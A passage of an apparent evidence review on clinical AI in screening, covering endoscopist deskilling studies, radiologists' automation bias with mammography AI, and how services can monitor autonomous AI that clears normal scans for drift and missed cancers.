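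The patients changed after Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022 and the centres gave the free slots to people on their waiting lists. The number of diagnostic colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, including those done with AI. The extra patients may have had fewer adenomas. The adjustment for age and sex would not fully correct for this, and the reason for the colonoscopy was unknown for more than a third of patients. The records also did not include how long the endoscopists spent looking.

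The results from procedures done with AI add to the doubt. An earlier randomised trial found that the same software raised detection by about a fifth, so the Polish endoscopists should have found adenomas in about 34% of these procedures if their skill and mix of patients had not changed. They found them in 25.3%, less than their rate before they had any AI. Either they had become worse even with the software's help, or the later patients had fewer adenomas.

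*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) also objects that a real loss of skill is hard to reconcile with two other measures, which did not fall significantly. This objection is weaker than it looks. The average number of adenomas found per colonoscopy did fall, from 0.54 to 0.43, but the study was too small to rule out chance. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, stayed at about 0.06 per colonoscopy. That is more reassuring, but so few were found that the true detection rate could have dropped by about half without the study detecting it.

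The decline was also concentrated in a few people. The five female endoscopists' detection rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the 14 men's fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, a change that could be due to chance. If the women had kept their earlier rate, the overall rate would have fallen by about two percentage points instead of six. Budzyń and colleagues also found the largest falls at the centres where detection had been highest. They suggest this may be regression to the mean, in which a rate that is high partly by luck tends to drop the next time it is measured. That could explain why the best performers fell furthest, but not why the average fell.

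If the decline is real, it happened quickly. The 734 AI procedures in the study come to about 39 for each endoscopist. The endoscopists also used the software on some patients whom the study left out, but three months of part-time use is very little next to a career averaging 27.6 years. It seems more likely that they looked less hard than that they forgot what an adenoma looks like. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that people who get used to AI become less motivated and less focused without it. Doctors might recover from that much faster than from a loss of knowledge.

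The Polish study also illustrates a problem with trials such as EDITH, in which the same clinicians work with and without AI. The endoscopists had a higher detection rate before the software arrived than they did afterwards, even when they used it. A comparison limited to the months after it arrived would miss this and show only that AI appeared to raise detection from 22.4% to 25.3%.

### Norway: no clear change after AI was withdrawn

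Yuichi Mori of the University of Oslo worked on both the Polish study and a later Norwegian one that reached a different result. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 endoscopists at three clinics through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each endoscopist worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The study did not randomise this order, so it was a before-and-after comparison like the Polish study, but it had a third phase and many more procedures per endoscopist.

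The Norwegian researchers counted colonoscopies in which the endoscopist found at least one polyp, or growth, that she judged to be 5 mm or larger:

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI was withdrawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The odds ratio after AI was withdrawn, compared with before it was introduced, was 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12) for the experienced group and 1.03 (0.79 to 1.34) for the less experienced group. Three of the six in the experienced group found polyps more often than at the start, and three less often.

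The less experienced group's rate rose from 31.9% to 36.3% mostly because the three endoscopists with the lowest starting rates did a smaller share of the procedures in the last phase, only 14 to 25 each. If all seven had kept their original rates, the group's rate would still have risen to 35.8%, so the increase is weak evidence that they learned from AI.

Pedersen and colleagues correctly conclude that they observed no deskilling, but their results don't rule out a moderate loss. At the lower end of the interval, the experienced endoscopists' rate would have fallen from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large a drop as in Poland. For the less experienced group, ordinary learning could also have hidden a loss. Their last phase came an average of 17 months after their first, and they might have improved in that time even without AI. But Pedersen and colleagues cite a study in which trainees' detection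 stopped rising after their first 300 colonoscopies.

The experienced endoscopists did no better with AI. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that some may have disliked using it, and a few found its sound signal disturbing. People who don't benefit much from a tool have little reason to depend on it, so this group may be a poor test of what happens to people who do depend on it.

### Why the results might differ

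The difference between the two studies could be due to chance. Their confidence intervals overlap at odds ratios between 0.76 and 0.89, so both sets of data would fit a drop of between two and five percentage points for an endoscopist who started at 28%.

The studies also measured different things. The Polish rate includes adenomas of any size, confirmed in a laboratory, while the Norwegian rate excludes anything under 5 mm. In a randomised trial described by Sánchez, most of the extra adenomas that AI helped endoscopists find were small. If endoscopists come to rely on AI mainly for small growths, they could get worse at finding them without it, and the Norwegian measure would miss the decline. A loss limited to small growths would also fit the unchanged number of advanced adenomas in Poland, and would be less dangerous for patients.

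Pedersen and colleagues instead favour timing as the explanation. The Polish endoscopists switched between days with AI and days without it, so they may have kept waiting for prompts on the days without it. The Norwegian endoscopists had stopped using AI altogether, so any such habit could have worn off. On average, the experienced Norwegian endoscopists did their last-phase procedures about four months after their AI-phase ones, so a brief dip in performance just after withdrawal would have been diluted.

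A Japanese study counts against this explanation. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura et al., 2025) covers a hospital that had AI in half its colonoscopy rooms for three years. Its endoscopists therefore also switched between working with and without AI, but their unaided detection did not decline. Those who started with a detection rate of at least 25% continued to improve, according to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), and the others stayed about the same. In Poland, detection rates fell furthest at the centres where they had started highest.

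| | Poland | Norway | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endoscopists | 19 | 13 | 53 |
| Colonoscopies analysed | 1,443 | 5,013 | 4,712 |
| What counted as a find | Any adenoma | A polyp of 5 mm or more | Any adenoma |
| Where AI was during unaided work | In use on other days | Withdrawn | In use in other rooms |
| Unaided detection after AI | Fell from 28.4% to 22.4% | No significant change | No decline |

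An editorial on the Japanese study, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls it a reassuring signal. It is reassuring, but endoscopists could have improved for other reasons over the three years, masking a loss caused by AI. The study also took place at a single hospital, did not randomise patients, and excluded more than two-thirds of those who had colonoscopies there.

The three studies make a rapid and general loss of skill unlikely, but a modest loss is still possible. In *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026), Mori says that researchers need more studies to confirm the Polish finding. Even so, the Polish study is the one that people cite. Lenharo presents it as showing "how quickly AI tools can erode human abilities" and does not mention the Norwegian or Japanese results. Sánchez's review also appraises only the Polish study on this question, although the other two came out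 before its last search in August 2026.

Evidence on people who learn with AI from the start is even more limited. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) compared only six endoscopists and found that those trained with AI did better in later independent work than those trained without it.

### No test of radiologists, but plenty of worry

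A study like the Polish one would be much harder in breast screening because cancers are so much rarer than adenomas. Suppose radiologists' unaided detection fell by the same proportion, from 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women to about 5. Researchers would need about 50,000 unaided readings from before radiologists started using AI and another 50,000 from after to detect that drop reliably. The Polish study used 1,443 colonoscopies. Testing radiologists on a set of old scans that includes many known cancers would take far fewer readings, although they would know it was a test and might look harder.

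There is more evidence about whether clinicians fear losing their skills. The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* questioned 1,692 American physicians in January and February 2026 and found that 88% were at least mildly concerned about skill loss. Concern was greater among those with less than ten years in practice. In a survey for Wolters Kluwer's *Clinicians and patients are calling for greater oversight in healthcare AI use*, 77% of doctors and 70% of nurses were concerned. Fierce Healthcare's *Wolters Kluwer Health survey examines AI use and concerns among clinicians, patients* reports that the survey covered 355 American clinicians. But Diagnostic Imaging reports another survey in which only 39% of respondents expressed concern about over-reliance and loss of skills.

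The results probably differ this much largely because the surveys worded the question differently. The 88%, for instance, includes people who were only mildly concerned. None of the surveys tested skill, and a doctor could feel less confident without AI while working just as well. *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (Tanner, 2026) reports that Eric Poon, the chief health information officer at Duke Health, told a conference that "when the AI is not there, everybody is uncomfortable". That discomfort might make clinicians more careful.

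### What airline pilots keep and what they lose

Airline pilots have worked with automation for decades. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) describes an experiment in which 16 of them flew a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots could still control the aircraft by hand and scan their instruments fairly well, even those who said they seldom practised. They had more trouble with the mental tasks that automation normally handles, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display, working out the next step in the route and recognising that an instrument had failed.

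This partly contradicts Bainbridge, who expected physical skills to fade as well as mental ones. Pilots whose minds wandered more when the automation was on tended to do worse on the mental tasks, which suggests that supervising a machine attentively might help preserve some skill. But the researchers had no record of how well these pilots flew before they relied on automation, so they could not measure how much skill anyone had lost.

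In a reply to van de Sande and colleagues and other critics, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori argue that heavy automation has weakened pilots' manual skills. They cite *Flying the Needles*, a 2016 study by Haslbeck and Hoermann in which 126 airline pilots flew a landing approach by hand in a simulator. Long-haul pilots strayed further from the correct path than short-haul pilots. Long-haul pilots make only a few flights a month, so they also get fewer landings of any kind. They therefore resemble both a doctor who works with AI help and a radiologist who has fewer scans to read because AI has cleared some.

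It is hard to say which of these skills reading a scan most resembles. A practised search of an image is something like scanning instruments, which the pilots in the first study still did well. Realising that a reassuring AI result is wrong is more like recognising a failed instrument, which they did badly. If the comparison holds, a radiologist could stay good at spotting suspicious shadows but become worse at questioning the AI.

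### Help with every case, or fewer cases

An endoscopist who uses AI still examines every patient and sees as much normal bowel as before, but she loses practice at searching without prompts. A radiologist whose service uses AI to clear normal scans reads far fewer scans, but each one she reads gives her practice at searching unaided, provided that the AI has not marked it.

Whether clearing would do more or less harm than AI assistance therefore depends on what causes any loss of skill. Two Israeli gastroenterologists, Levartovsky and Kopylov, also wrote to the journal about the Polish study. They suggested that users end up looking for the AI's marks instead of for polyps, and cited an experiment in which endoscopists moved their eyes less when AI was on. If this habit caused the Polish decline, clearing should be less harmful than assistance, because the radiologist reads scans without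 AI marks.

Skill may instead fade because people do less of the work. In that case, having AI clear normal scans should erode skill more than AI assistance does, because assistance takes no cases away. Lenharo describes a 2018 study of accountants who had used an automated accounting system for more than a decade. When they lost the system, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. This suggests that handing over a task completely can erode skill, but the risk to radiologists is probably smaller because they would still read scans, including nearly all the ones with cancer.

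The two kinds of loss would also differ in the errors they cause and how soon they appear. If the finding is right, the Polish endoscopists missed more adenomas within three months. The studies of reading volume suggest that radiologists who read fewer normal scans would mainly raise more false alarms, probably over a longer period. A service that tested its radiologists only for missed cancers, a few months after it began using AI to clear scans, could therefore overlook a rise in false alarms, which is the more likely problem.

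van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, prefer to speak of "skill reallocation". When a tool reliably takes over part of a task, they argue, clinicians practise that part less and turn their attention to others. An endoscopist might spend less effort on watching for polyps and more on making sure that the camera sees behind every fold. In their view this becomes unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the abilities that people need when the AI is absent or wrong.

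Sometimes a lost skill is no longer needed. Nabil Chehade, a surgeon and executive at the MetroHealth System in Ohio, told the conference that Tanner covered that he once worried about young surgeons who had trained on keyhole and robotic operations and did not know how to open an abdomen if something went wrong. Fifteen or twenty years later, he said, they no longer need to, because surgeons can deal with many of those complications without open surgery. Radiologists' skill at reading the scans that AI clears could also become unnecessary if AI became so reliable that services never had to return those scans to them. Until then, a service that uses AI to clear scans still needs radiologists who can read them.

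Services may also combine clearing with AI support, as the Córdoba trial's AI strategy did. A radiologist who worked only that way would read about a third as many scans as before, all with AI support, so she would risk both kinds of skill loss. None of the colonoscopy studies tested such an extreme change. The Polish and Japanese endoscopists did a large share of their procedures without AI throughout, and the Norwegian endoscopists used it for only a few months.

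Van de Sande and colleagues recommend scheduled periods of work with the AI switched off, and separate records of how well clinicians do with and without it. For a service like Córdoba's, the simplest way to do this would be to hide the AI's marks on some of the scans that radiologists still read. But radiologists there would have found about four fewer cancers if the marks had been hidden on a tenth of those scans.

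## Do clinicians catch AI errors on the scans they still read?

Radiologists catch some of AI's errors on the scans they read, but apparently fewer when they can see its results. In a British experiment, a typical reader working without AI found 10 of 14 cancers that the software had missed. A typical reader who could see the software's results found five or six. Findings like this have led some researchers to propose that AI and radiologists read different scans instead of the same ones. Having AI clear normal scans is one way to do that.

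### Misses and false alarms in Nottingham

In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) tested 10 readers from the NHS Breast Screening Programme with a median of 14 years' experience. Each reader judged 60 mammograms without AI, then again six weeks later with software from Lunit, while cameras tracked her eyes. The software marked any area it scored 10 or above on a scale from 0 to 100. The team deliberately included 14 scans on which the software had missed the cancer and 14 normal scans on which it had marked harmless areas.

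| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI missed the cancer: readers' median sensitivity | 71% | 39% |
| AI missed the cancer: fixations per second | 0.47 | 0.44 |
| AI raised a false alarm: readers' median specificity | 21% | 39% |
| AI raised a false alarm: length of each fixation | 0.56 seconds | 0.54 seconds |

Where the AI had missed a cancer, readers made about 6% fewer fixations (pauses of the eye on one spot) than they did without the AI. Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, quotes the researchers' view that readers missed these cancers because they searched less. But such a small change seems unlikely to explain why detection fell by nearly half. Readers may also have looked straight at some tumours and decided they were harmless because the AI had not marked them.

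Readers recognised more normal scans when the AI raised false alarms, perhaps because a mark with a low score reassures a reader who was already worried about that spot. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes one normal mammogram on which six of the 10 readers had marked something suspicious when reading unaided. The AI marked three areas on it but gave them low scores of 35, 35 and 10. When readers could see those scores, only two still found the scan suspicious.

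Everyone read the scans without AI first, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of AI from the effect of rereading them. Readers were more inclined to call both kinds of scan normal in the second round, as Al-Bazzaz's Swedish readers were when they reread with AI. Under signal detection theory, a general shift towards "normal" large enough to explain the rise in specificity would by itself have cut sensitivity from 71% to about 51%. The AI's failure to mark those cancers might then account for only the remaining 12 points of the fall. This estimate is rough because each median comes from 14 scans.

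The experiment also can't show whether AI support does more harm than good, because the software missed 14 of the 40 cancers in the set. If it missed only one in five, a 32-point fall in detection of those cancers would lower overall sensitivity by 6.4 points, and the AI's marks would have to raise detection of the other cancers by 8 points to make up for it. In the Swedish trial MASAI, sensitivity was 6.7 points higher with AI, so any losses of this kind were smaller than the gains.

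### How far experience protects readers

Experienced readers also follow wrong advice, but less often than beginners do. RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* describes a 2023 experiment in which Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for breast imaging findings. The radiologists saw a suggested category for each scan and believed that it came from AI, but the researchers had made the suggestions up. All of the first 10 were right, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Sánchez gives the share of scans that the radiologists rated correctly:

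| Radiologists' experience | Right suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These figures compare results with correct and incorrect AI advice, so the gaps include both the help from correct advice and the harm from incorrect advice. Choosing the exact category is also a stricter test than deciding whether to recall a woman.

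Experience seems to protect readers better against false alarms. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), nine readers looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in the arteries of the brain. When AI marked a harmless feature, inexperienced readers rated 23% of the scans as unremarkable, down from 63% without AI. Very experienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable with or without AI. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026) tested breast imaging residents in a simulation. Wrong estimates of cancer risk cut the share of correct decisions about the patient's care from 84.0% to 67.3%, and most of that fall came from residents early in their training.

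A skilled radiologist can examine a spot the AI has marked and recognise it as harmless. But when the AI misses a cancer, she has to find it herself, and experienced readers in Nottingham often failed to. If experienced readers learn to dismiss false alarms by reading normal scans, as the studies of reading volume suggest, having AI clear those scans could weaken that skill. However, none of these experiments tested readers before and after they lost routine work.

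### When the AI is usually right

A 2025 Dutch eye-tracking study had a more favourable result. At Radboud University Medical Center, 12 radiologists read mammograms from 150 women, half of whom had cancer, with and without Transpara. RSNA's *AI Helps Radiologists Spot More Lesions in Mammograms* reports that they separated cancers from normal scans more accurately with AI. The area under the curve (AUC), the usual summary measure, rose by 4%. Sensitivity rose from 81.7% to 87.2% and specificity from 89% to 91.1%, according to Hall, though either change could be due to chance.

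The Radboud readers also searched less of the image when they had AI. Their gaze covered 9.5% of the breast instead of 11.1%, but they spent longer on each lesion area, 5.4 seconds instead of 4.4. Jessie Gommers, who co-led the study, thinks low AI scores reassured the radiologists and let them move quickly through clearly normal scans. That habit helps when a low score is nearly always right, but a similar habit would have done more harm in Nottingham, where the AI had missed a third of the cancers.

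A reliable AI's rare errors may therefore be harder to catch. In an editorial on the Nottingham study quoted by Hall, the Viennese radiologist Paola Clauser warned that experienced readers who are used to a good system might not notice when its performance changes after a software update.

*Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) studied the ordinary hospital work of 389 radiologists at an American health system that introduced AI to find blood clots in the lungs on CT scans. The radiologists rejected 30% of the clots the AI reported in the first year and 12% in the second. They may have learned that the AI's reports were usually right, or they may have stopped questioning them, and the study cannot show which.

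When the AI found no clot, radiologists disagreed in 2% to 3% of cases. Most of those patients probably had no clot, so the low rate doesn't prove that radiologists were deferring to the AI. The rate stayed much the same over the years, so there is no sign that they gradually stopped looking for clots the AI had missed. Radiologists differed widely in how often they disagreed when the AI did flag a clot, and their years of experience did not clearly predict this.

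### Checking a first reader's marks

*Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of radiologists who could see and change a first reader's marks. The mammograms came from 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer. For a random half of the cases, the first reader was AI software from Hera-MI, a company that took part in the research. For the rest, it was one of five radiologists. Four other radiologists then reviewed every case, and for half the cases they knew whether a person or AI had gone first.

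Each second reader judged each breast separately, which gave 1,760 paired readings. With human and AI first readers combined, the results were:

| First reader's result | Paired readings | Second reader's changes |
|---|---|---|
| Missed a cancer | 52 | Found 20 |
| Raised a false alarm | 394 | Rejected 193 |
| Marked a cancer correctly | 316 | Rejected 13 |
| Called a normal breast normal | 998 | Raised 55 false alarms |

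Second readers corrected 49% of the false alarms and 38% of the missed cancers. They were more willing to overrule AI than a colleague. When first readings were equally accurate, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high if AI had read first, mainly because second readers rejected more of its false alarms. Telling them whether AI or a colleague had read first raised the rate at which they corrected errors from 13.6% to 19.1%.

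However, final sensitivity was lower when AI read first. The AI and the human first readers had similar sensitivity, 83.6% and 84.3%. After the second reading, sensitivity was 85.2% when AI had read first and 90.7% when a radiologist had. Second readers rejected 13 cancers that the AI had marked. If they had accepted those marks, sensitivity with AI first would have been about 92%.

Distrust of AI cannot fully explain these rejections, because in six of the 13 the radiologist did not know whether the AI or a human had made the mark. Sossavi and colleagues suggest that the tumours were faint, that the AI's boxes were the wrong size to draw attention to them, or that too many false alarms had distracted the readers. The AI had raised far more false alarms than the human first readers (its specificity was 71.5%, and theirs was 84.5%). The radiologists also had no earlier mammograms to compare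 with, and they saw many more cancers than they would in screening, which may have made them more alert.

### The case for dividing the work

Radiologists who combined AI results perfectly with their own judgement would do at least as well with AI as without it. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that radiologists fall well short of this ideal. They had 227 radiologists estimate the probability of disease on chest X-rays, sometimes with AI's estimates and sometimes with the patient's clinical history. The reference standard was the average opinion of five chest specialists.

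The AI alone was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, but seeing its estimates did not improve their accuracy on average. The estimates helped when they gave a very low probability of disease and did harm when they were uncertain. Clinical history, which the AI did not have, reduced the radiologists' average error by 4%, but they combined this useful information poorly with the AI's estimates.

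To describe how the radiologists changed their minds, Agarwal and colleagues fitted this equation, in which log-odds are the logarithm of the odds that disease is present:

log-odds with AI = b × (evidence from AI) + d × (log-odds without AI)

Ideally, radiologists would give full weight to both the AI's evidence (b = 1) and their own estimate (d = 1), counting only the AI evidence that told them something new. The best-fitting values were 0.26 for b and 0.88 for d, so radiologists gave AI too little weight. For example, if a radiologist thinks there is a 20% chance of disease and the AI's result is new evidence that should multiply the odds by four, her estimate should rise to 50%. With these weights, it rises only to about 30%. The researchers call this underweighting of AI evidence automation neglect.

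Radiologists also mistakenly treated the AI's estimate as independent evidence, even though it was based on the same X-ray they had read. A radiologist might notice a faint shadow and correctly decide that it is harmless. If the AI then gives a middling score because of the same shadow, she may count the score as a new reason for suspicion. In 22.5% of cases, treating the AI's estimate as independent implied an adjustment in the opposite direction from the correct one. This helps explain how radiologists could give AI too little weight in general and still abandon a correct reading because of it.

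Agarwal and colleagues then calculated who should read each X-ray, weighing errors against the cost of radiologists' time. AI would decide the cases on which it was confident. Radiologists would read most of the others without seeing the AI's results, and a few with them. Even if missing disease were considered extremely harmful, radiologists would read only about half the X-rays.

The calculation treats radiologists' performance as fixed. If they became less skilled after AI took the easy cases, or read differently because only doubtful ones were left, the best division of cases would change. The calculation also considers one disease at a time and uses an academic AI system published in 2019. It might be best to give a newer system more of the cases, but radiologists might also make better use of it.

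An experiment outside medicine supported a similar division of work. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) found that people checking facts online made less effort when the AI was confident. The best policy let the AI decide those cases and gave people the uncertain ones along with its prediction, although showing the prediction added almost nothing to the benefit of dividing the cases.

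In 2025, Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard, who also worked on the chest X-ray experiment, and Eric Topol of Scripps Research drew on findings like this to propose that AI and radiologists work separately. RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* describes their three ways of doing this. AI could prepare a patient's history before the radiologist reads the scan, or it could draft the report afterwards. A service could also let AI clear normal cases and send abnormal ones to a radiologist. Rajpurkar and Topol do not think the evidence supports complete automation, and they want hospitals to pilot these arrangements and publish the results.

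Keeping a human reader may not make AI safe for routine scans. If a radiologist who sees a low AI score seldom disagrees with it, her reading takes time but provides little oversight. The German PRAIM study offers some support for this concern. Eisemann and colleagues report that radiologists spent 16 seconds or less on half of the scans that AI had tagged as normal. Radiologists found cancers on scans with this tag at about 55% of the rate in the comparison group, where nobody could see the tag.

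In Nottingham, readers using AI also found about 55% as many of the cancers the AI missed as they had found without it. The close match is probably a coincidence, and the German figure comes from only 45 cancers in groups that may have differed. But both results suggest that a reader's check loses much, but not all, of its value when the reader can see the AI's verdict.

In the Córdoba trial, radiologists reading low-scoring scans without AI found one cancer for every 3,600 readings. If seeing the AI's low scores had cut the detection rate to 55% of that level, they would have needed about 6,600 readings to find each cancer.

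### Reading before seeing the AI's result

The simplest way to limit AI's influence is to have the radiologist decide before she sees its result. Filippo Pesapane, a breast radiologist in Milan, gives trainees this advice in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, calling it the easiest protection available against anchoring on someone else's answer. Many approved products already work this way, according to *The Future of Breast Cancer Diagnosis in Japan with AI and Ultrasonography*.

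Researchers have tested using AI after the radiologist's reading mainly as a way to catch human errors, as with the "safety net" in PRAIM and the AI check after double reading in GEMINI. Neither study shows whether reading first helps radiologists catch what the AI misses. It should, because they finish searching before they see that the AI marked nothing. They might still search less carefully if they know that AI will check their work, or drop a correct suspicion when the AI doesn't flag it.

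In one version of the chest X-ray experiment, 35 radiologists judged 50 X-rays without AI and then again with it. Agarwal and colleagues found no evidence in this limited test that the order of reading affected accuracy, so forming their own opinion first may not be enough for radiologists to make good use of AI. The Radboud team is now testing whether radiologists should see AI information as soon as they open a case or only when they ask for it.

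### Showing doubt, or hiding doubtful results

Software could also flag its unreliable results for radiologists. At a 2026 radiology conference, Manisha Bahl of Massachusetts General Hospital and her colleagues presented a system that sorts its results into reliable positives, reliable negatives and uncertain results, and advises radiologists to rely on their own judgement for the uncertain ones. In *Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias*, Hall (2026) reports a sensitivity of 95% with this system, 73.3% with standard AI and 61.7% without AI.

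That is a very large gain, but specificity and AUC did not differ significantly, and Bahl called for larger studies. The figures also combine scans the AI got right with scans it got wrong, so they do not show whether radiologists caught more of its errors. A system like this cannot warn radiologists about an error that it classes as reliable.

Hiding doubtful AI results altogether can lead clinicians to leave more patients untreated. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, asked 259 American clinicians to choose treatments for hospital patients who were struggling to breathe. On the cases that the AI got wrong, clinicians made 62% of treatment decisions correctly without AI and 50% when they saw its predictions. Another group saw a message that the model "defers to you" in place of the wrong predictions. Their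 accuracy fell between these two figures, but they left patients who needed treatment untreated more often than clinicians working without AI did.

The researchers knew the right answers, so they could hide every wrong AI prediction, which no real system could do. Even then, clinicians did not behave as they would have without AI. Some may have taken the lack of a prediction as a sign that nothing was wrong. A radiologist could make the same mistake with a mammogram that the AI has not marked. The effect was strongest in clinicians who had not used AI at work before, so training might reduce it.

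### Keeping one reader independent

Having someone read the scan without seeing the AI's result is the safeguard with the most evidence from real screening. In Córdoba and in the German study by Lehnen and colleagues, radiologists reading this way found cancers that the AI had missed. Sossavi and colleagues cite one study in which AI tended to overlook very small tumours without calcium deposits, while people more often missed larger tumours with deposits. In another study they cite, AI missed 14% of invasive cancers, and experts could spot some of those when they looked again.

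An independent reader who notices a cancer can still be overruled. If she and the AI disagree, the case usually goes to arbitration, where people may again give the AI's opinion too much or too little weight. Sossavi and colleagues cite evidence from the Swedish ScreenTrustCAD study that participants in consensus discussions took suspicious findings less seriously when AI had flagged them than when radiologists had.

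Clinicians who read these scans independently also lose the AI's help, which was the source of Córdoba's gain in detection. A service with two readers could show the AI's results to only one of them, but it would have to keep both readers. A service with one reader could show her the AI's result after she records her own, but this works only if she reads the scan as carefully as she would without the AI.

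## How can a service find errors in scans nobody reads, and take the work back?

Some faults change the share of scans the AI clears, so a service can notice them within days. A modest rise in missed cancers is much harder to detect. To notice that misses had doubled, a service would have to re-read about 40,000 cleared scans or wait years for the cancers to surface. It could then return to full human reading only if it still had enough practised readers.

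### What Vara's monitoring can see

Vara's monitoring software is called ATMON, short for Autonomous-Triage Monitoring. According to Vara, ATMON monitors each site for changes in the mammography machines, system faults and shifts in daily performance, and tracks the site's cancer detection and recall rates. If the signals move outside set limits, it returns the site to full radiologist reading. In VI Partners' *Vara receives world-first CE certification for autonomous AI in breast cancer screening* (2026), Stefan Bunk, Vara's technical chief, credits the certificate to this monitoring and not just the AI model.

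Some of these signals respond quickly. Suppose a service screens 100,000 women a year and AI clears 64% of their scans, as in Córdoba. In a typical week it would clear about 1,230 of 1,920 scans, and chance alone would seldom move that share by more than two percentage points. If a new machine raised the share to 70%, the service could detect the change within a week.

The cancer detection rate is a much weaker signal. If the AI began to miss 0.4 cancers per 1,000 cleared scans instead of 0.2, the service would find about 13 fewer cancers a year out of roughly 700. It would have to screen about 2.6 million women to detect a drop that small reliably. Vara's software handles more than 250,000 screenings a month, so even Vara would need over ten months of data, and that would be enough only if every site had developed the same fault.

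Vara's announcement does not include ATMON's limits or how often a site has crossed them. Narrow limits would send sites back to full reading because of chance variation, and wide ones would let real faults continue.

Who does the monitoring also matters. Vara's *Autonomous AI for European Breast Screening* describes ATMON as "run by us". The company tunes the thresholds and tells hospitals about its findings and decisions in review sessions. Vara has monitored 7.2 million readings, far more than any hospital could. But it also sells the software, and every return to full reading takes away the saving its customer paid for. In *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices* (2026), the Royal College of Radiologists advises British hospitals to name someone responsible for monitoring and to run their own audits, in addition to whatever the supplier does.

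### Drift at two London services

Researchers from Google and the NHS saw how a threshold can go out of date, as *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports. Between November 2023 and February 2024 they ran Google's mammography AI in the background at two London screening services. It analysed 9,266 women's scans without affecting their care. The researchers had set its thresholds using scans from 2016, and after about two weeks they had to change them:

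| Share of women recalled | Service 1 | Service 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First weeks: first human reader | 3.8% | 5.3% |
| First weeks: AI, original threshold | 11.3% | 12.3% |
| Later weeks: first human reader | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| Later weeks: AI, new threshold | 6.7% | 10.0% |

The researchers wanted the share of women recalled by the AI to be at most two percentage points above the first reader's. The new threshold achieved this at one service, but at the other the AI's share was still more than five points above.

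The AI distinguished cancers from normal scans about as well on the new scans as on the old ones, with an AUC of 0.98 on both, but its scores had shifted upwards. Newer equipment was probably one cause. In the older scans, the AI recalled 10.9% of women imaged on a newer Hologic machine and 6.3% of those imaged on its predecessor. The mix of women had also changed.

If the AI had been clearing scans, a rise in scores would have led it to clear fewer, which would have been inconvenient but safe. A fall in scores would be more dangerous, because the AI would clear more scans, including more with cancer, and the radiologists might welcome the shorter list without questioning it.

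The London team used the recall rate as a stand-in for accuracy because it did not yet know which women would turn out to have cancer. Results varied so much from week to week that drift was hard to tell from chance. A stable rate can also hide drift, because it can stay the same if the AI begins flagging more harmless spots and fewer cancers. DeepHealth, a company that makes mammography AI, relied on a stable rate when it concluded that its software had not drifted significantly, reporting that the share of scans flagged as suspicious barely changed over a year.

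The Royal College of Radiologists suggests tracking how often AI and radiologists disagree. In its example, a rise from 3% to 8% in disagreements about collapsed lungs prompts a review of the cases. A service can't do this for cleared scans, because it has no radiologist's opinion to compare with the AI's. The College describes a routine upgrade to mammography software that tripled an AI's recall rate, and it recommends extra checks after any change to the AI or the imaging equipment. British regulations now require hospitals to keep a list of the software versions they use.

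Updates to the AI can change which cancers it clears. Larsen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, ran two versions of Transpara on 117,709 Norwegian mammograms. Each version gave about 80,000 of them a score from 1 to 7, the range that Córdoba cleared. The older version, which Córdoba used, put 32 cancers that radiologists had found at screening in that range, and the newer version put only 10 there. But the newer version also lowered the scores of 11 cancers that the older one had given the top score, and both radiologists had considered three of those at least moderately suspicious. A service that updates its AI could therefore miss fewer cancers overall while starting to miss some that radiologists find suspicious.

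### Re-reading a sample of cleared scans

The most direct way to count missed cancers is to have someone read a random sample of the cleared scans. OncoDaily reports that Córdoba's cleared scans included 11 cancers, or 0.55 per 1,000. The rate among ordinary mammograms was about 0.2 per 1,000.

Suppose the rate starts at 0.2 per 1,000 (p₀) and doubles to 0.4 (p₁). The service wants an 80% chance of noticing the rise and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm. The number of scans it must re-read is roughly:

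n = (1.645 × √p₀ + 0.842 × √p₁)² ÷ (p₁ − p₀)²

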